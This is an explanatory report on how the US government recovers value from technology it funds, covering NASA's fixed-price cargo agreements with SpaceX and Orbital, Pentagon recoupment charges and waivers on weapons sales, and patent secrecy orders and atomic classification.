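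Each agreement set fixed payments for milestones, such as a design review or an engine test. NASA paid only after the firm had passed the milestone, and the firm covered any overrun. SpaceX's original agreement had 22 milestones worth up to $278 million. Some early milestones required a firm to prove that it had raised its share of the money.

Rocketplane Kistler, the other firm NASA chose in 2006, could not raise the $500 million it had promised. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying $32.1 million of a possible $207 million, and offered the remaining $170 million in a new competition, which Orbital Sciences won. Kistler said that investors had refused to take the risk unless NASA committed to buying flights. NASA's program manager, Alan Lindenmoyer, concluded that the agency shouldn't expect firms to raise money from financial markets without such a commitment.

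In December 2008 NASA awarded fixed-price cargo contracts worth $1.6 billion to SpaceX and $1.9 billion to Orbital. Neither had yet flown the rocket it was selling, and SpaceX's smaller Falcon 1 had first reached orbit three months earlier. NASA feared that waiting for successful flights would leave the International Space Station without enough supplies for more than two years. In 2011 it added $118 million to each firm's development agreement. SpaceX reached the station in May 2012, more than two and a half years behind schedule, and Orbital followed in September 2013.

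The firms kept their vehicles, designs and inventions, and they could sell to anyone. NASA could claim rights to their data only if they failed to perform. It specified how much cargo they had to be able to deliver each year but not the size of the rocket, and it couldn't end an agreement merely because its plans had changed. By allowing the firms this freedom, NASA gave up things it would normally receive. For example, it wanted extra units of a radio that SpaceX had developed for communicating with the station, which it might have used on other spacecraft, but it had no authority under the agreement to accept them.

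### How much did NASA save?

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimates what a conventional program might have cost. NAFCOM is a model that predicts the cost of a space vehicle from technical details and assumptions about how the work is managed. NASA first ran it with data SpaceX supplied in 2010, then again after visiting the company.

| Estimated cost of Falcon 9, $ million in 2010 prices | Conventional approach | Commercial approach |
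|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3,977 | 1,695 |
| Estimate after the visit | 1,383 | 443 |
| Estimate after the visit, without fee, program support and contingency | 900 | 443 |

In SpaceNews, SpaceX put the cost of Falcon 9 up to its first launch at just over $300 million. Hackler puts development and demonstration at about $400 million, "up to 10 times less than projected". But that comparison uses NASA's first estimate, which the agency replaced after finding errors. For instance, some of the structure's weight had been entered as electronics, which cost far more per pound. On the revised figures, a conventional program would have cost about three and a half times as much as Falcon 9 did.

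Even that ratio probably overstates the saving. The revised conventional estimate includes a fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, which the commercial one omits. Without those items, the conventional estimate is about twice the commercial one. The model also assumes that a commercial team is efficient and has stable requirements, so its results aren't evidence that commercial contracts produce such teams.

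The estimates compare ways of managing the work and don't measure savings from other customers. NASA could have used a fixed price and light supervision even for a rocket that only it would buy. The prospect of other sales helped by giving firms a reason to invest. SpaceX put $454 million into developing its rocket and cargo capsule, and the government put in $396 million.

### Why did Falcon 9 find customers when Antares did not?

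SpaceX and Orbital worked under nearly the same terms. In 2008, each contracted with NASA to deliver 20 metric tons of cargo, but Orbital planned fewer, more expensive flights.

| | SpaceX | Orbital |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own spending on development | $454 million | $590 million |
| Government spending on development | $396 million | $425 million, including launch site funding from other sources |
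| First cargo contract | $1.6 billion for 12 flights | $1.9 billion for 8 flights |
| Average price per flight | $133 million | $238 million |
| Average price per kilogram | $80,000 | $95,000 |

NASA had chosen SpaceX and Orbital for different strengths. It liked SpaceX's technology and its plan to win a share of the launch market. After Kistler's failure, it wanted a partner that already had the money, and Orbital did. Orbital also hoped its rocket, Antares, would replace the Delta II, a medium-sized rocket that the Air Force was about to stop buying. Doug Cooke, the NASA official who selected Orbital, agreed that a replacement was needed.

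Orbital built its Antares rocket by buying proven parts and integrating them. A Ukrainian firm built the first stage, which used refurbished engines that a Russian company had made decades earlier for the Soviet moon program. This was a sensible way to meet a fixed price, and Orbital reached the station about as quickly as SpaceX did, counting from the start of each agreement. But it left Orbital with little control over its costs and suppliers. An Antares exploded seconds after liftoff in October 2014, and Orbital had to switch to newer Russian engines. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then cut off the supply of both engines and first stages, and that version of the rocket last flew in 2023. Every Antares flight up to then, except the test flight, was a NASA cargo mission to the station.

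SpaceX made much of its rocket itself. It estimated that each dollar it sent to outside suppliers really cost $3 to $5, because of subcontractors' overhead and profit. Falcon 9 could also launch large communications satellites, for which there was an established market, while Antares was too small for most of them. In the example at the start of this section, a company with no outside customers needs $105 million a launch, which makes outside customers even harder to find. Orbital was in much the same position, while SpaceX's outside customers reduced the amount it needed per launch, which made it easier to find more.

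SpaceX then created its own demand for launches. It learned to land and reuse Falcon 9's first stage, and in 2019 it began launching large batches of satellites for Starlink, its internet service. Falcon rockets flew more than 130 times in 2024, and about two-thirds of those flights carried Starlink satellites. Starlink is an indirect spinoff in the sense that NASA's agreement helped pay for the rocket that made it affordable, though not for Starlink itself.

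SpaceX was already working on its Falcon rockets and a cargo capsule, Dragon, when NASA announced the program. The company had planned to build the five-engine Falcon 5 next, but NASA's cargo needs led it to go straight to the nine-engine Falcon 9. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told Hackler that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running". Although she was speaking about an important customer, SpaceX's financial troubles at the time make her claim believable. Orbital had begun developing Antares with its own money in 2007, before NASA chose it, so the agreement probably sped up the development of both companies' rockets.

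### Where did this leave NASA by 2026?

NASA got cargo flights at a much lower cost than the Shuttle's, according to Hackler. The 2008 contract prices were still well above those the firms had projected in their proposals, and Lindenmoyer attributed the increase partly to added requirements and better knowledge of the costs. Falcon 9's later success lowered SpaceX's costs further, but under fixed prices NASA benefits only if competition lowers the next price.

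NASA tried to preserve that competition. In 2016 it chose three companies for a second round of cargo contracts worth up to $14 billion, according to its inspector general. One was Sierra Nevada, whose Dream Chaser spaceplane had not flown by the end of 2025. Another was Orbital, now part of Northrop Grumman, which has launched its cargo capsule on SpaceX's Falcon 9 since its own Antares rocket ran out of parts. A fault that grounded Falcon 9 could therefore stop two supposedly independent cargo services at once.

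In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* describes the two firms as still working to certify and operate their spacecraft. In 2024 Boeing's capsule took two astronauts to the station but had trouble with its thrusters, and NASA brought the astronauts home in a SpaceX Dragon the following March.

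NASA is also a much smaller part of SpaceX's business than it was in 2008. Only a handful of Falcon's flights in 2024 were NASA cargo and crew missions, and SpaceX's stated goal is to enable people to live on other planets. In June 2025 its founder, Elon Musk, said during a public quarrel with President Trump that SpaceX would retire Dragon. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to take crews to the station.

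Critics can fairly say that NASA replaced a vehicle it controlled with one whose owner has other priorities. Defenders can reply that the Shuttle was a single vehicle too, and that NASA had to rely on Russia to carry its astronauts after the Shuttle retired. Because SpaceX has other customers, NASA also doesn't have to pay to keep Falcon 9 in production, and avoiding that expense was one purpose of the program. NASA now describes commercial buying as the default for many of its missions. In 2013 its safety advisers encouraged other agencies to consider similar methods, but said the approach wouldn't suit every program and credited good management as well as fixed payments.

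NASA's dependence on SpaceX comes more from competitors' failure to match the company than from its right to sell to others. The maker of Antares had the same right but found no market for the rocket. To keep a stronger second supplier, NASA would have had to pay more, which would have used up some of the savings that outside customers made possible.

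## How has the Pentagon charged for commercial and export sales of what it paid to develop?

The Pentagon has tried recoupment, which makes other buyers pay part of the development cost. In 1967 it began charging for weapons sold abroad. It later charged for civilian products derived from military ones, and in 1992 it stopped charging for anything that contractors sold themselves. Federal law still requires the charge on major weapons that the US government sells to other governments, but the Pentagon has waived nearly all of these charges. NASA, by contrast, asked SpaceX and Orbital for no share of their sales to other customers and hoped to benefit from lower prices instead.

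### How the charge works

A pro rata charge divides the government's nonrecurring cost equally among all the units it expects to be made, for American and foreign buyers together:

charge per unit = nonrecurring cost ÷ (units already made + units planned)

The cost includes the research, development and testing that the government paid for, plus one-time production expenses such as special tooling and pilot models. It leaves out general machine tools and buildings, which come under separate rules on rent.

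GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (2018) describes a sensor program whose nonrecurring cost the Air Force put at $660 million. The Air Force expected buyers to take 250,000 sensors, so it set the charge at $2,640 each. A foreign government that wanted ten sensors would owe $26,400 on top of the price. If foreign buyers took a tenth of all the sensors, the United States would recover $66 million and bear the other $594 million.

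When the United States and partner countries pay for development together, each side recovers its own share. Sales of the jointly developed Evolved Sea Sparrow missile carry an American charge of $47,442 and a second charge of $35,279 that the Pentagon collects for its partners. The Pentagon can waive only the American charge.

Whether a buyer owes anything for development costs depends partly on who makes the sale. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to a foreign government or international organization and usually handles the purchase for it. In a direct commercial sale, the foreign government buys from the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025). The sale is called commercial because the seller is a company, though the customer may well be an army.

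The charge now applies only to major defense equipment. An item falls in this category if the government lists it as significant military equipment and it either had more than $50 million in nonrecurring research and development costs or cost more than $200 million in total to produce. A fighter aircraft easily qualifies, while a rifle might qualify only because the government buys so many.

### What a wrong forecast does

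Officials set the charge long before they know how many units will be sold. Suppose a missile has a nonrecurring cost of $1 billion, and the Pentagon expects 1,000 to be made, 200 of them for export. It sets the charge at $1 million per missile. In each row of the table, a fifth of the missiles are exported, so foreign buyers should pay a fifth of the cost, or $200 million.

| Missiles actually made | Exported | Correct charge per missile | Collected at $1 million each |
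|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | $2 million | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 200 | $1 million | $200 million |
| 2,000 | 400 | $0.5 million | $400 million |

If the missile sells badly, American taxpayers cover $100 million that foreign buyers should have paid, and if it sells well, those buyers pay twice their share. The rules require collection to stop once the government has recovered its full cost, but that wouldn't help the buyers in the last row, because the $400 million collected is far below the $1 billion cost. An error in the forecast of development costs distorts the charge in the same way.

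The military services review charges every two years, but under the Department of Defense's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs (NCs) on Sales of U.S. Items* (2013), a revised charge doesn't apply to agreements that buyers have already accepted. Officials may also waive an increase that results from correcting the production estimate. Both rules make the price predictable for buyers, but they leave taxpayers with much of the development cost when a weapon sells worse than expected.

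GAO's *Foreign Military Sales and Nonrecurring Cost Recoupments* (1986) reported that every pro rata charge GAO examined was inaccurate, partly because the Pentagon could not predict costs and quantities and partly because it made calculation errors.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon either improve the system or charge a flat percentage of the price. A flat rate needs no forecast, and it would also suit products without countable units, such as software or AI models. But it doesn't reflect how much the government spent. GAO's *Military Exports* (1995) compared the two methods for 68 weapons and found that the existing charges averaged 5.18 percent of the price but varied widely. A flat 3 percent would have raised the charge for Boeing's KC-135A tanker from $220,000 to $540,000 and cut the charge for the F-15E fighter from $3.94 million to $900,000. The Pentagon kept the pro rata method,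 and in 1986 it argued that a flat rate would not recover the "proportionate" share that the law required.

### How the charge spread to spinoffs

From 1974 to 1977 the Pentagon charged up to 4 percent of the sales price. Congress made the charge compulsory in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 to control both American costs and the extent of weapons sales abroad. The requirement covered only government-to-government sales, as GAO's *Requirement That U.S. Companies Recover U.S. Government Research and Development Costs* (1984) explains. The Pentagon charged for contractors' own sales as a matter of policy, so it could later end those charges without asking Congress.

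By the late 1980s, the policy covered much more than weapons. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Collection of Nonrecurring Costs from DoD Contractors for Commercial Sales* (1990) describes an August 1985 directive that required defense contracts to include a recoupment clause. The contractor had to pay when it sold an item at home or abroad that had been developed for the Pentagon, or when it licensed another firm to make the item or use the technology. For items too small to count as major defense equipment, the charge was 5 percent of the Pentagon's inventory price.

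The directive also required firms to pay for spinoffs. If a commercial product was less than 90 percent "common" with the military one, the firm paid a share of the military product's charge in proportion to what the two products had in common. For a civilian radar that was 60 percent common with a military radar carrying a $100,000 charge, the firm would owe $60,000. This approach suits a product that reuses military parts, but it would miss much of the value when a firm reuses only what its staff learned. IBM would have owed little or nothing for SABRE under such a rule, although SABRE drew on the company's experience with SAGE. Officials also negotiated terms for particular products, such as an airliner engine whose core came from a bomber.

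### Why collection was weak

The Pentagon relied on contractors to report their sales. GAO's *Collecting Research and Development Costs on Commercial Military Sales* (1986) found that the Pentagon did not know about most sales agreements between defense contractors and foreign customers and could not make sure it was paid.

The Inspector General's audit, published in 1990, shows how this happened at four companies that sold to the Army.

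Boeing was still paying a charge set in 1971 for its CH-47 helicopter. The full charge was $100,000, of which Boeing paid $93,600 and the engine maker the rest. The Army proposed raising it to $159,759 in 1980 and to $260,047 in 1987, but the Pentagon agency responsible for approving the increases did not approve them. The agency wanted the Army to build up the figure from the cost of the original model, and Army staff were unsure where the cost records were. Boeing delivered 36 commercial helicopters in the meantime and paid about $3.1 million. It would have owed another $2.4 million at the proposed rates.

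Saco Defense sold 5,252 machine guns commercially without paying the $106,513 it owed in development charges. The company had listed each sale in monthly letters to the Army, but the Army's contracting staff did not know about the charges, even though the Pentagon had published them in its manuals. The charge for one of the guns was only $1.82, so collecting it may have cost more than it brought in.

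Sanders Associates sold 69 systems that protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. It didn't report the sales because its staff thought the charge applied only to exact copies of the military product. The auditors judged that the two versions it sold had about 80 and 70 percent in common with the Army's, and said the company owed $31,798. But the government did not set a charge for this system until October 1988, after Sanders had sold 61 of the 69.

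The fourth company, Textron Lycoming, paid the right amount for its engines but late. Four contractors are too few to show how much the Pentagon lost overall, and the sums were small beside the $129 million it collected on all commercial and foreign military sales in fiscal 1988. The audit suggests that the government was partly at fault, since Boeing and Saco had reported what they sold. New rules in May 1989 required contractors to report sales to a central office, pay within 30 days and certify each year that they had reported everything.

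### The end of the charge on commercial sales

Three years later, the Pentagon dropped most of the system. An interim rule effective June 26, 1992 ended the charge on everything except major defense equipment exported for military use. The Department of Defense (1992) specified that the products no longer charged included "spinoffs and derivatives of military products". Contractors could ask to renegotiate existing contracts to lower the charge.

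The Pentagon proposed to exempt commercial sales of major weapons as well. The Department of Defense's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs on Sales or Licensing of U.S. Items* (1992) says the aim was to reduce the "financial and administrative burden on contractors". According to GAO, the Pentagon also wanted American firms to compete better abroad. From January 13, 1993, the charge applied only to foreign military sales.

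Ending the charge on direct commercial sales gave up revenue. The Pentagon collected $222.1 million on those sales in fiscal 1990 to 1992, about 40 percent of the $559.4 million it recovered in total. Its officials estimated in 1995 that restoring the charge would raise $198 million in fiscal 1998 and 1999.

It also created an imbalance the Pentagon hadn't intended. According to *Nonrecurring Cost (NC) Recoupment Charge Policy Change*, a summary from the time, officials wanted to treat direct and government sales equally. The Bush administration planned to ask Congress to repeal the requirement for government sales too, but Congress kept it. A foreign government could therefore avoid the charge by buying a weapon from the manufacturer instead of through the Pentagon, if the manufacturer was willing and allowed to sell it directly.

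### What remains of the charge

The Arms Export Control Act still requires the Pentagon to recover a proportionate amount of its nonrecurring cost on foreign military sales of major defense equipment. Part 165 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the calculation, and Department of Defense Directive 2140.02 repeats it for the department's staff. Officials still set charges one item at a time. For example, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Establish Nonrecurring Cost Recoupment Charges for Advanced Electronic Warfare (ADVEW)* (2025) set them for an electronic warfare system in April 2025.

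The waivers matter more than the calculation. The Pentagon may waive the charge on a sale to help NATO members and certain other allies use the same equipment as American forces, or to encourage foreign purchases under coproduction agreements. It may also do so if the sale would save the Pentagon enough on its own purchases, or if the charge would probably lose the sale. Congress added the last of these grounds in 1996 at the urging of the Aerospace Industries Association, according to *Audit Finds Pentagon Waived Requirement to Repay Taxpayers $16 Billion* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had opposed the change.

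GAO's two reports show how far waivers have replaced collection. The table uses fiscal years.

| Period | Collected, $ million | Waived, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 178 | 163 |
| 1994 | 181 | 273 |
| 2012–2017, total | 106 | Nearly 16,000 |

Norway's purchase of missiles and Turkey's purchase of several kinds of weapons accounted for about 90 percent of the waivers in 1994. Officials justified Norway's as a way to standardize equipment and linked Turkey's to American rights to use bases there. From 2012 to 2017, the Pentagon approved 810 of the 813 waivers that buyers requested, including 471 to standardize equipment and 338 to avoid losing a sale. Buyers in the Middle East received nearly all of the $9.2 billion waived to avoid losing sales.

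The $16 billion is an upper limit, because governments often buy less than they planned. In 2013 the Pentagon approved a waiver of up to $799 million on 768 Patriot missiles, but the buyer cut its order to 248 and the waiver fell to $258 million. GAO could not verify how much the Pentagon ultimately waived. Some of the $106 million it collected may also have come from sales agreed before 2012. Even so, the agency that runs the program told GAO that it waives nearly all such costs.

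The policy changed slightly in 2025. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's June 11 memorandum, *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs on Foreign Military Sales Cases* (2025), the Pentagon collects 5 percent of the nonrecurring charge on waiver requests submitted from July 1. A buyer of the Air Force's sensor would pay $132 instead of the full $2,640. The buyer pays at the start of the sale, and the money goes into the Special Defense Acquisition Fund, which the Pentagon uses to buy equipment ahead of foreign orders. In the 1990s the receipts went to the Treasury, and the Pentagon could spend them only if Congress appropriated the money.

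If the Pentagon had collected 5 percent of the charges it agreed to waive from 2012 to 2017, it would have received up to $800 million, more than seven times what it did collect. The new policy therefore raises revenue substantially, but American taxpayers still bear 95 percent of the amount that the law would otherwise require buyers to repay.

### Fairness to taxpayers or lost sales?

Supporters of recoupment argue that a foreign army that benefits from American research should pay for part of it, and that the public shouldn't subsidize arms makers. The Project On Government Oversight called attempts to abolish the charge "corporate welfare at its worst". Some arms control advocates told GAO in 1995 that higher prices were useful because they might reduce sales and keep weapons out of other countries.

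Industry representatives told GAO that any addition to the price could reduce orders for American firms, along with jobs and tax revenue. They also pointed out that the United States would have developed the weapons for its own forces anyway. Fewer exports also mean higher unit costs for the Pentagon.

The last point can be put into numbers. Suppose the charge on a sale comes to C in total, and the sale would save the Pentagon S on its own purchases. If there is a probability p that the charge drives the buyer away, the Pentagon can expect (1 − p) × (C + S) by charging and S by waiving. It does better to charge when:

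p < C ÷ (C + S)

If the charge is $100 million and the savings are $50 million, the Pentagon should charge unless it thinks the chance of losing the buyer is more than two-thirds. If the savings are $300 million, it should waive the charge once that chance passes one-quarter. The formula leaves out alliances, jobs and the effects of the weapons themselves, which may matter more than the money.

The Pentagon rarely has the figures needed for this comparison. Officials told GAO that they generally calculate the savings only when a buyer cites them as the reason for a waiver, because the calculation takes so much data and analysis. Buyers cited savings only twice from 2012 to 2017, and the Pentagon approved one of the requests, for $460,000.

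No one has shown how many sales the charge loses, either. GAO's 1995 report records the views of both sides but doesn't measure the effect on exports. It notes that the United States had been the world's leading arms exporter since 1990, with almost half of the market. The Pentagon was still charging on commercial sales for part of that time, so the charge didn't prevent American firms from leading. They might have sold more without it, since 5 percent of the price could sway a buyer choosing between two similar aircraft.

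The officials' reasons for granting waivers are not entirely consistent. They told GAO that avoiding a lost sale matters more than collecting a charge that may be only a small fraction of the price. But the smaller the charge, the less likely it is to decide the sale. They also said that foreign governments have come to expect waivers and see them as a discount, and that a refusal could strain relations. This is a better argument for continuing to grant waivers than for having started, because the Pentagon's past approvals created the expectation.

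Taxpayers have a stronger case for the charge when the buyer has no close alternative or badly wants to use the same equipment as American forces. Industry's case for a waiver is stronger when rivals offer something similar and exports would cut the Pentagon's own costs. By approving more than 99 percent of waiver requests, the Pentagon ignores this difference. A small charge on every buyer, as in the 2025 policy, avoids having to judge each sale, and at 5 percent of the full amount it is unlikely to lose many sales.

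The case for a charge is weaker for civilian spinoffs. Officials had to decide how much of a commercial product came from a military one, and contractors could avoid the charge by failing to report sales. A firm might also have redesigned a product to share less with the military version and so reduce the charge, which would waste money without changing how much the product had benefited from public research.

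### Shares in companies instead of charges on products

The US government has since also sought a return by taking shares. In August 2025 it agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, paying with money it had already promised the company as grants and program funding. As with recoupment, the argument is that taxpayers who finance a company should gain if it succeeds. With shares, the government doesn't have to forecast the number of units or measure what two products have in common. But the value of the shares depends on the whole company, so the government could lose money on a firm whose publicly funded product sells well, or gain from products it never paid for.

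That same month, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licenses. The government was charging for permission to sell, regardless of what it had contributed to the chips' development. Recoupment and revenue shares both give an agency a reason to welcome sales of what it funded, but a revenue share on restricted exports can also give it a reason to approve sales that it would otherwise block on security grounds.

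## How do secrecy orders and classification keep defense inventions off the market?

Recoupment only made a derived product more expensive, but secrecy lets officials block the sale of a product they think would help an adversary. Classification binds a contractor through its contract and its employees' security clearances. A secrecy order binds anyone who applies for a US patent on an invention that officials consider dangerous to publish, including a private inventor who has never dealt with the government. Secrecy controls products and patents better than it controls engineers' knowledge. In uranium enrichment, it may also have helped foreign firms take the lead.

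### What classification does to a contractor

President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covered information that the government owned, produced or controlled, which includes most of what a contractor produces for a secret program. Before a company can do classified work, the government must clear the company and every employee who will see the material. The contract specifies which details are classified and at what level. For example, a radar's existence may be public while its range and frequencies are secret. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and much of its defense business, and employees who leak secrets can go to prison.

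A firm that develops a radar with a secret signal-processing method and an ordinary power supply can sell the power supply commercially, subject to export controls. It can't sell a weather radar that would reveal the method until the agency declassifies it, even if the firm holds the rights to the invention. The contract still pays the firm's engineers and covers part of its overhead, including its IR&D, so classification blocks spinoffs that reuse the secret research but not those that depend only on the program's money. Officials can also release a technology on conditions, as they did with the core of a bomber's engine.

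### A secrecy order, step by step

To get a US patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. The government withheld some of these descriptions during both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made that power permanent, according to Nestor's law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026).

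Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first screen patent applications against a secret list of sensitive subjects. The last readable version, from 1971, is on the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page and includes chemical weapons, solar generators and inflatable boats. The government later released a 2009 version but blacked out almost everything except the broad headings. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each application.

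The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refers applications that raise security concerns to a defense agency, which decides whether they should be kept secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the agency must conclude that publishing a purely private invention would harm national security, but only that publication "might" do so if the government has a property interest in the invention, as it may when a contract paid for the work. In 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on whether to hold back economically significant patents as well, but national security is still the test.

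If the agency asks for secrecy, the patent commissioner must issue an order. The USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three types. The first mainly prevents unlawful exports and otherwise allows the widest possible use of the technical data. The second requires the applicant to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. The office uses the third, the general secrecy order, when neither of the others fits.

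The patent office continues to examine an application under a secrecy order but won't grant a patent. The order lasts one year, and the office renews it for up to another year each time the agency that requested it finds that the national interest still requires it. In peacetime there is no limit on the number of renewals. The Air Force had Alton Hornback's application for a sensor patent classified in 1987, and the order lasted until 1999, according to the law firm Finnegan. He received the patent in 2000, 14 years after he applied.

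Anyone who knowingly and willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order, or files for a foreign patent without permission, risks up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The patent commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim against the government.

An applicant can request a permit to show the invention to particular people, a change to the secrecy order, or its removal. The USPTO passes these requests to the appropriate defense agency. It expects only about 20 requests a year for disclosure or changes and 5 for removal, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Some applicants may see no point in asking, but many are probably contractors whose main customer already knows about the invention.

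An applicant can claim compensation once the USPTO confirms that it would allow the patent if not for the secrecy order. The claim can cover damage from the order and the government's use of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency that requested the order may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest, according to the statute's text on govinfo.

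### How many inventions are secret?

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that obtains the figures from the patent office, reported 5,792 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2018, the most since 1993. The table also includes the federation's figures for 2017 and figures for later years from its *Invention Secrecy Activity* tables. The 2020 figures imply that 5,878 orders were in force at the end of 2019.

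| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Most secrecy orders in force are renewals. From 2020 to 2024 the government issued 674 new orders and rescinded 81, so the total kept rising. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives an unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors.

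The federation uses the term "John Doe" order for a secrecy order on a private inventor whose invention the government has no property interest in. These made up half of the new orders in 2018 but only 11 percent from 2020 to 2024. The published figures don't show what share of all orders in force are John Doe orders. The federation says that most orders cover inventions developed with government support, so the typical secret invention probably belongs to a contractor or the government.

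The Navy requested 168 of the new secrecy orders in 2024 and the Air Force 113. Pentagon orders for classified data rose from 8 to 94 in a year, excluding those of foreign origin, but the figures don't show why. IPWatchdog's article puts the usual number of new orders at about 50 a year, which is roughly right for 2020 but far too low for 2024. The article covered a lawsuit in which the patent examiners' union had reason to present security work as a small part of the patent office's job.

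More than half of the new orders from 2020 to 2024 were export-control orders. According to the federation, the mildest orders prohibit export but allow other disclosures for legitimate business purposes, so a firm under one might still be able to sell its product in the United States. The total number of orders therefore overstates how many inventions secrecy has kept off the market entirely.

Few inventions seem to reach the market as patented products after release from secrecy. The USPTO told the federation that it had no record of a patent on any invention released in 2018. It granted three patents on formerly secret applications in 2015 and six in 2014. Some of the others may have become obsolete while secret, or may never have had a civilian use.

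### Why is compensation so hard to win?

In September 1969 James Constant, a radar expert in California, applied for a patent on a way to identify vehicles by radar. A coded label on a truck or railroad car would reflect a pattern of pulses. Dust, rain and smoke would interfere with the radar signal less than with an optical reading. In May 1970 the USPTO imposed a secrecy order, which surprised Constant because officials had already declassified the kind of radar he used. He petitioned for the order's removal within days, and the refusal came almost eleven months later. He then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, and the government lifted the order in August 1971. He received the patent a year later.

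Constant sued in 1978, claiming that the 15 months of secrecy had cost him loans, customers and his chance to enter the market before large companies. The court agreed to hear the case but said he would need concrete evidence of damage. He was the only witness at his trial in 1981. Judge Seto dismissed the claim in the U.S. Court of Claims' *Constant v. United States* (1982).

The judge found that two banks had turned Constant down without mentioning the secrecy order, and one had said his proposal was not a proper use of bank funds. His best evidence was a letter from the railroads' trade association, which returned his proposal and cited the order. But the railroads had already adopted a rival system of optical labels in 1967, and 92 percent of the freight cars sampled in July 1971 carried them. Constant had also never asked for permission to show his invention to potential customers.

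On this evidence Seto was probably right, but a good claim might still fail. The court in this case wanted proof that customers were interested, while the order prevented Constant from telling new customers what he was selling. A permit might help, but getting one depends on the agency that wanted the invention kept secret.

James Linick, an engineer who designed steerable munitions, had a stronger sales record, since the Swedish arms maker Bofors had paid him $2 million for two earlier patents. He sought $2.5 million in compensation for secrecy orders on three later patent applications, but lost in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims in *Linick v. USA* (2012). Judge Wheeler noted that Linick had been free to market his technology from 1997 until the first order in 2002 and had attracted no serious interest.

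Some inventors do get paid, such as Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who settled with the Air Force for $63,000 in 2015. But in *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2008), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims counted only three precedential decisions under the Invention Secrecy Act. Nestor quotes a 1980 House report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

Nestor also argues that some orders on private inventors may violate the First Amendment, because they forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The case for suppressing a private inventor's idea looks weaker, because the idea never belonged to the government. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, and that the Act as a whole may be constitutional. In 2013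 the Federation of American Scientists knew of no court challenge on these grounds.

### Atomic secrets and the private centrifuge

The strictest rules cover atomic energy. In other fields, information is secret only if an official decides it is. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead made data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power "restricted data" from the moment it existed, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The commission interpreted the rule to cover even discoveries that a private firm made with its own money. Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

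In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which needed some of the secret data to design reactors. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission issued access permits that let firms with cleared staff study restricted data relevant to their civilian business without holding a government contract. The firms still couldn't publish the data or show it to customers who lacked clearance.

Gas centrifuges were a difficult case for this arrangement because they could produce fuel for both power stations and bombs. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the lighter form that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier form drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in the lighter one. Many centrifuges in a row can enrich the gas enough for a reactor or, with more work, a weapon. American plants of the time used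 gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Private firms liked the centrifuge because they expected it to use much less power. But a centrifuge plant would be easier to hide, so the commission worried about other countries building one.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, developed centrifuges while the Soviet Union held him after the Second World War. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt his design at the University of Virginia, and his report on it was unclassified. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission tightened secrecy, and the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own centrifuge work. Zippe returned to Europe and continued his work there.

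Several American companies also took up centrifuge research. By the usual account, the commission decided in 1967 to end privately funded work and keep the research with its own contractors. Each additional firm working on centrifuges made it more likely that the designs would reach a country that wanted a bomb. The companies could do little to resist, because the commission treated their results as restricted data that they couldn't publish or sell freely.

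In the early 1970s the government reversed its policy and invited companies to study the technology again, but none built a commercial plant at the time. The government started its own centrifuge plant in Ohio and canceled it in 1985. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, became one of the world's main suppliers of enriched uranium and opened a commercial centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010.

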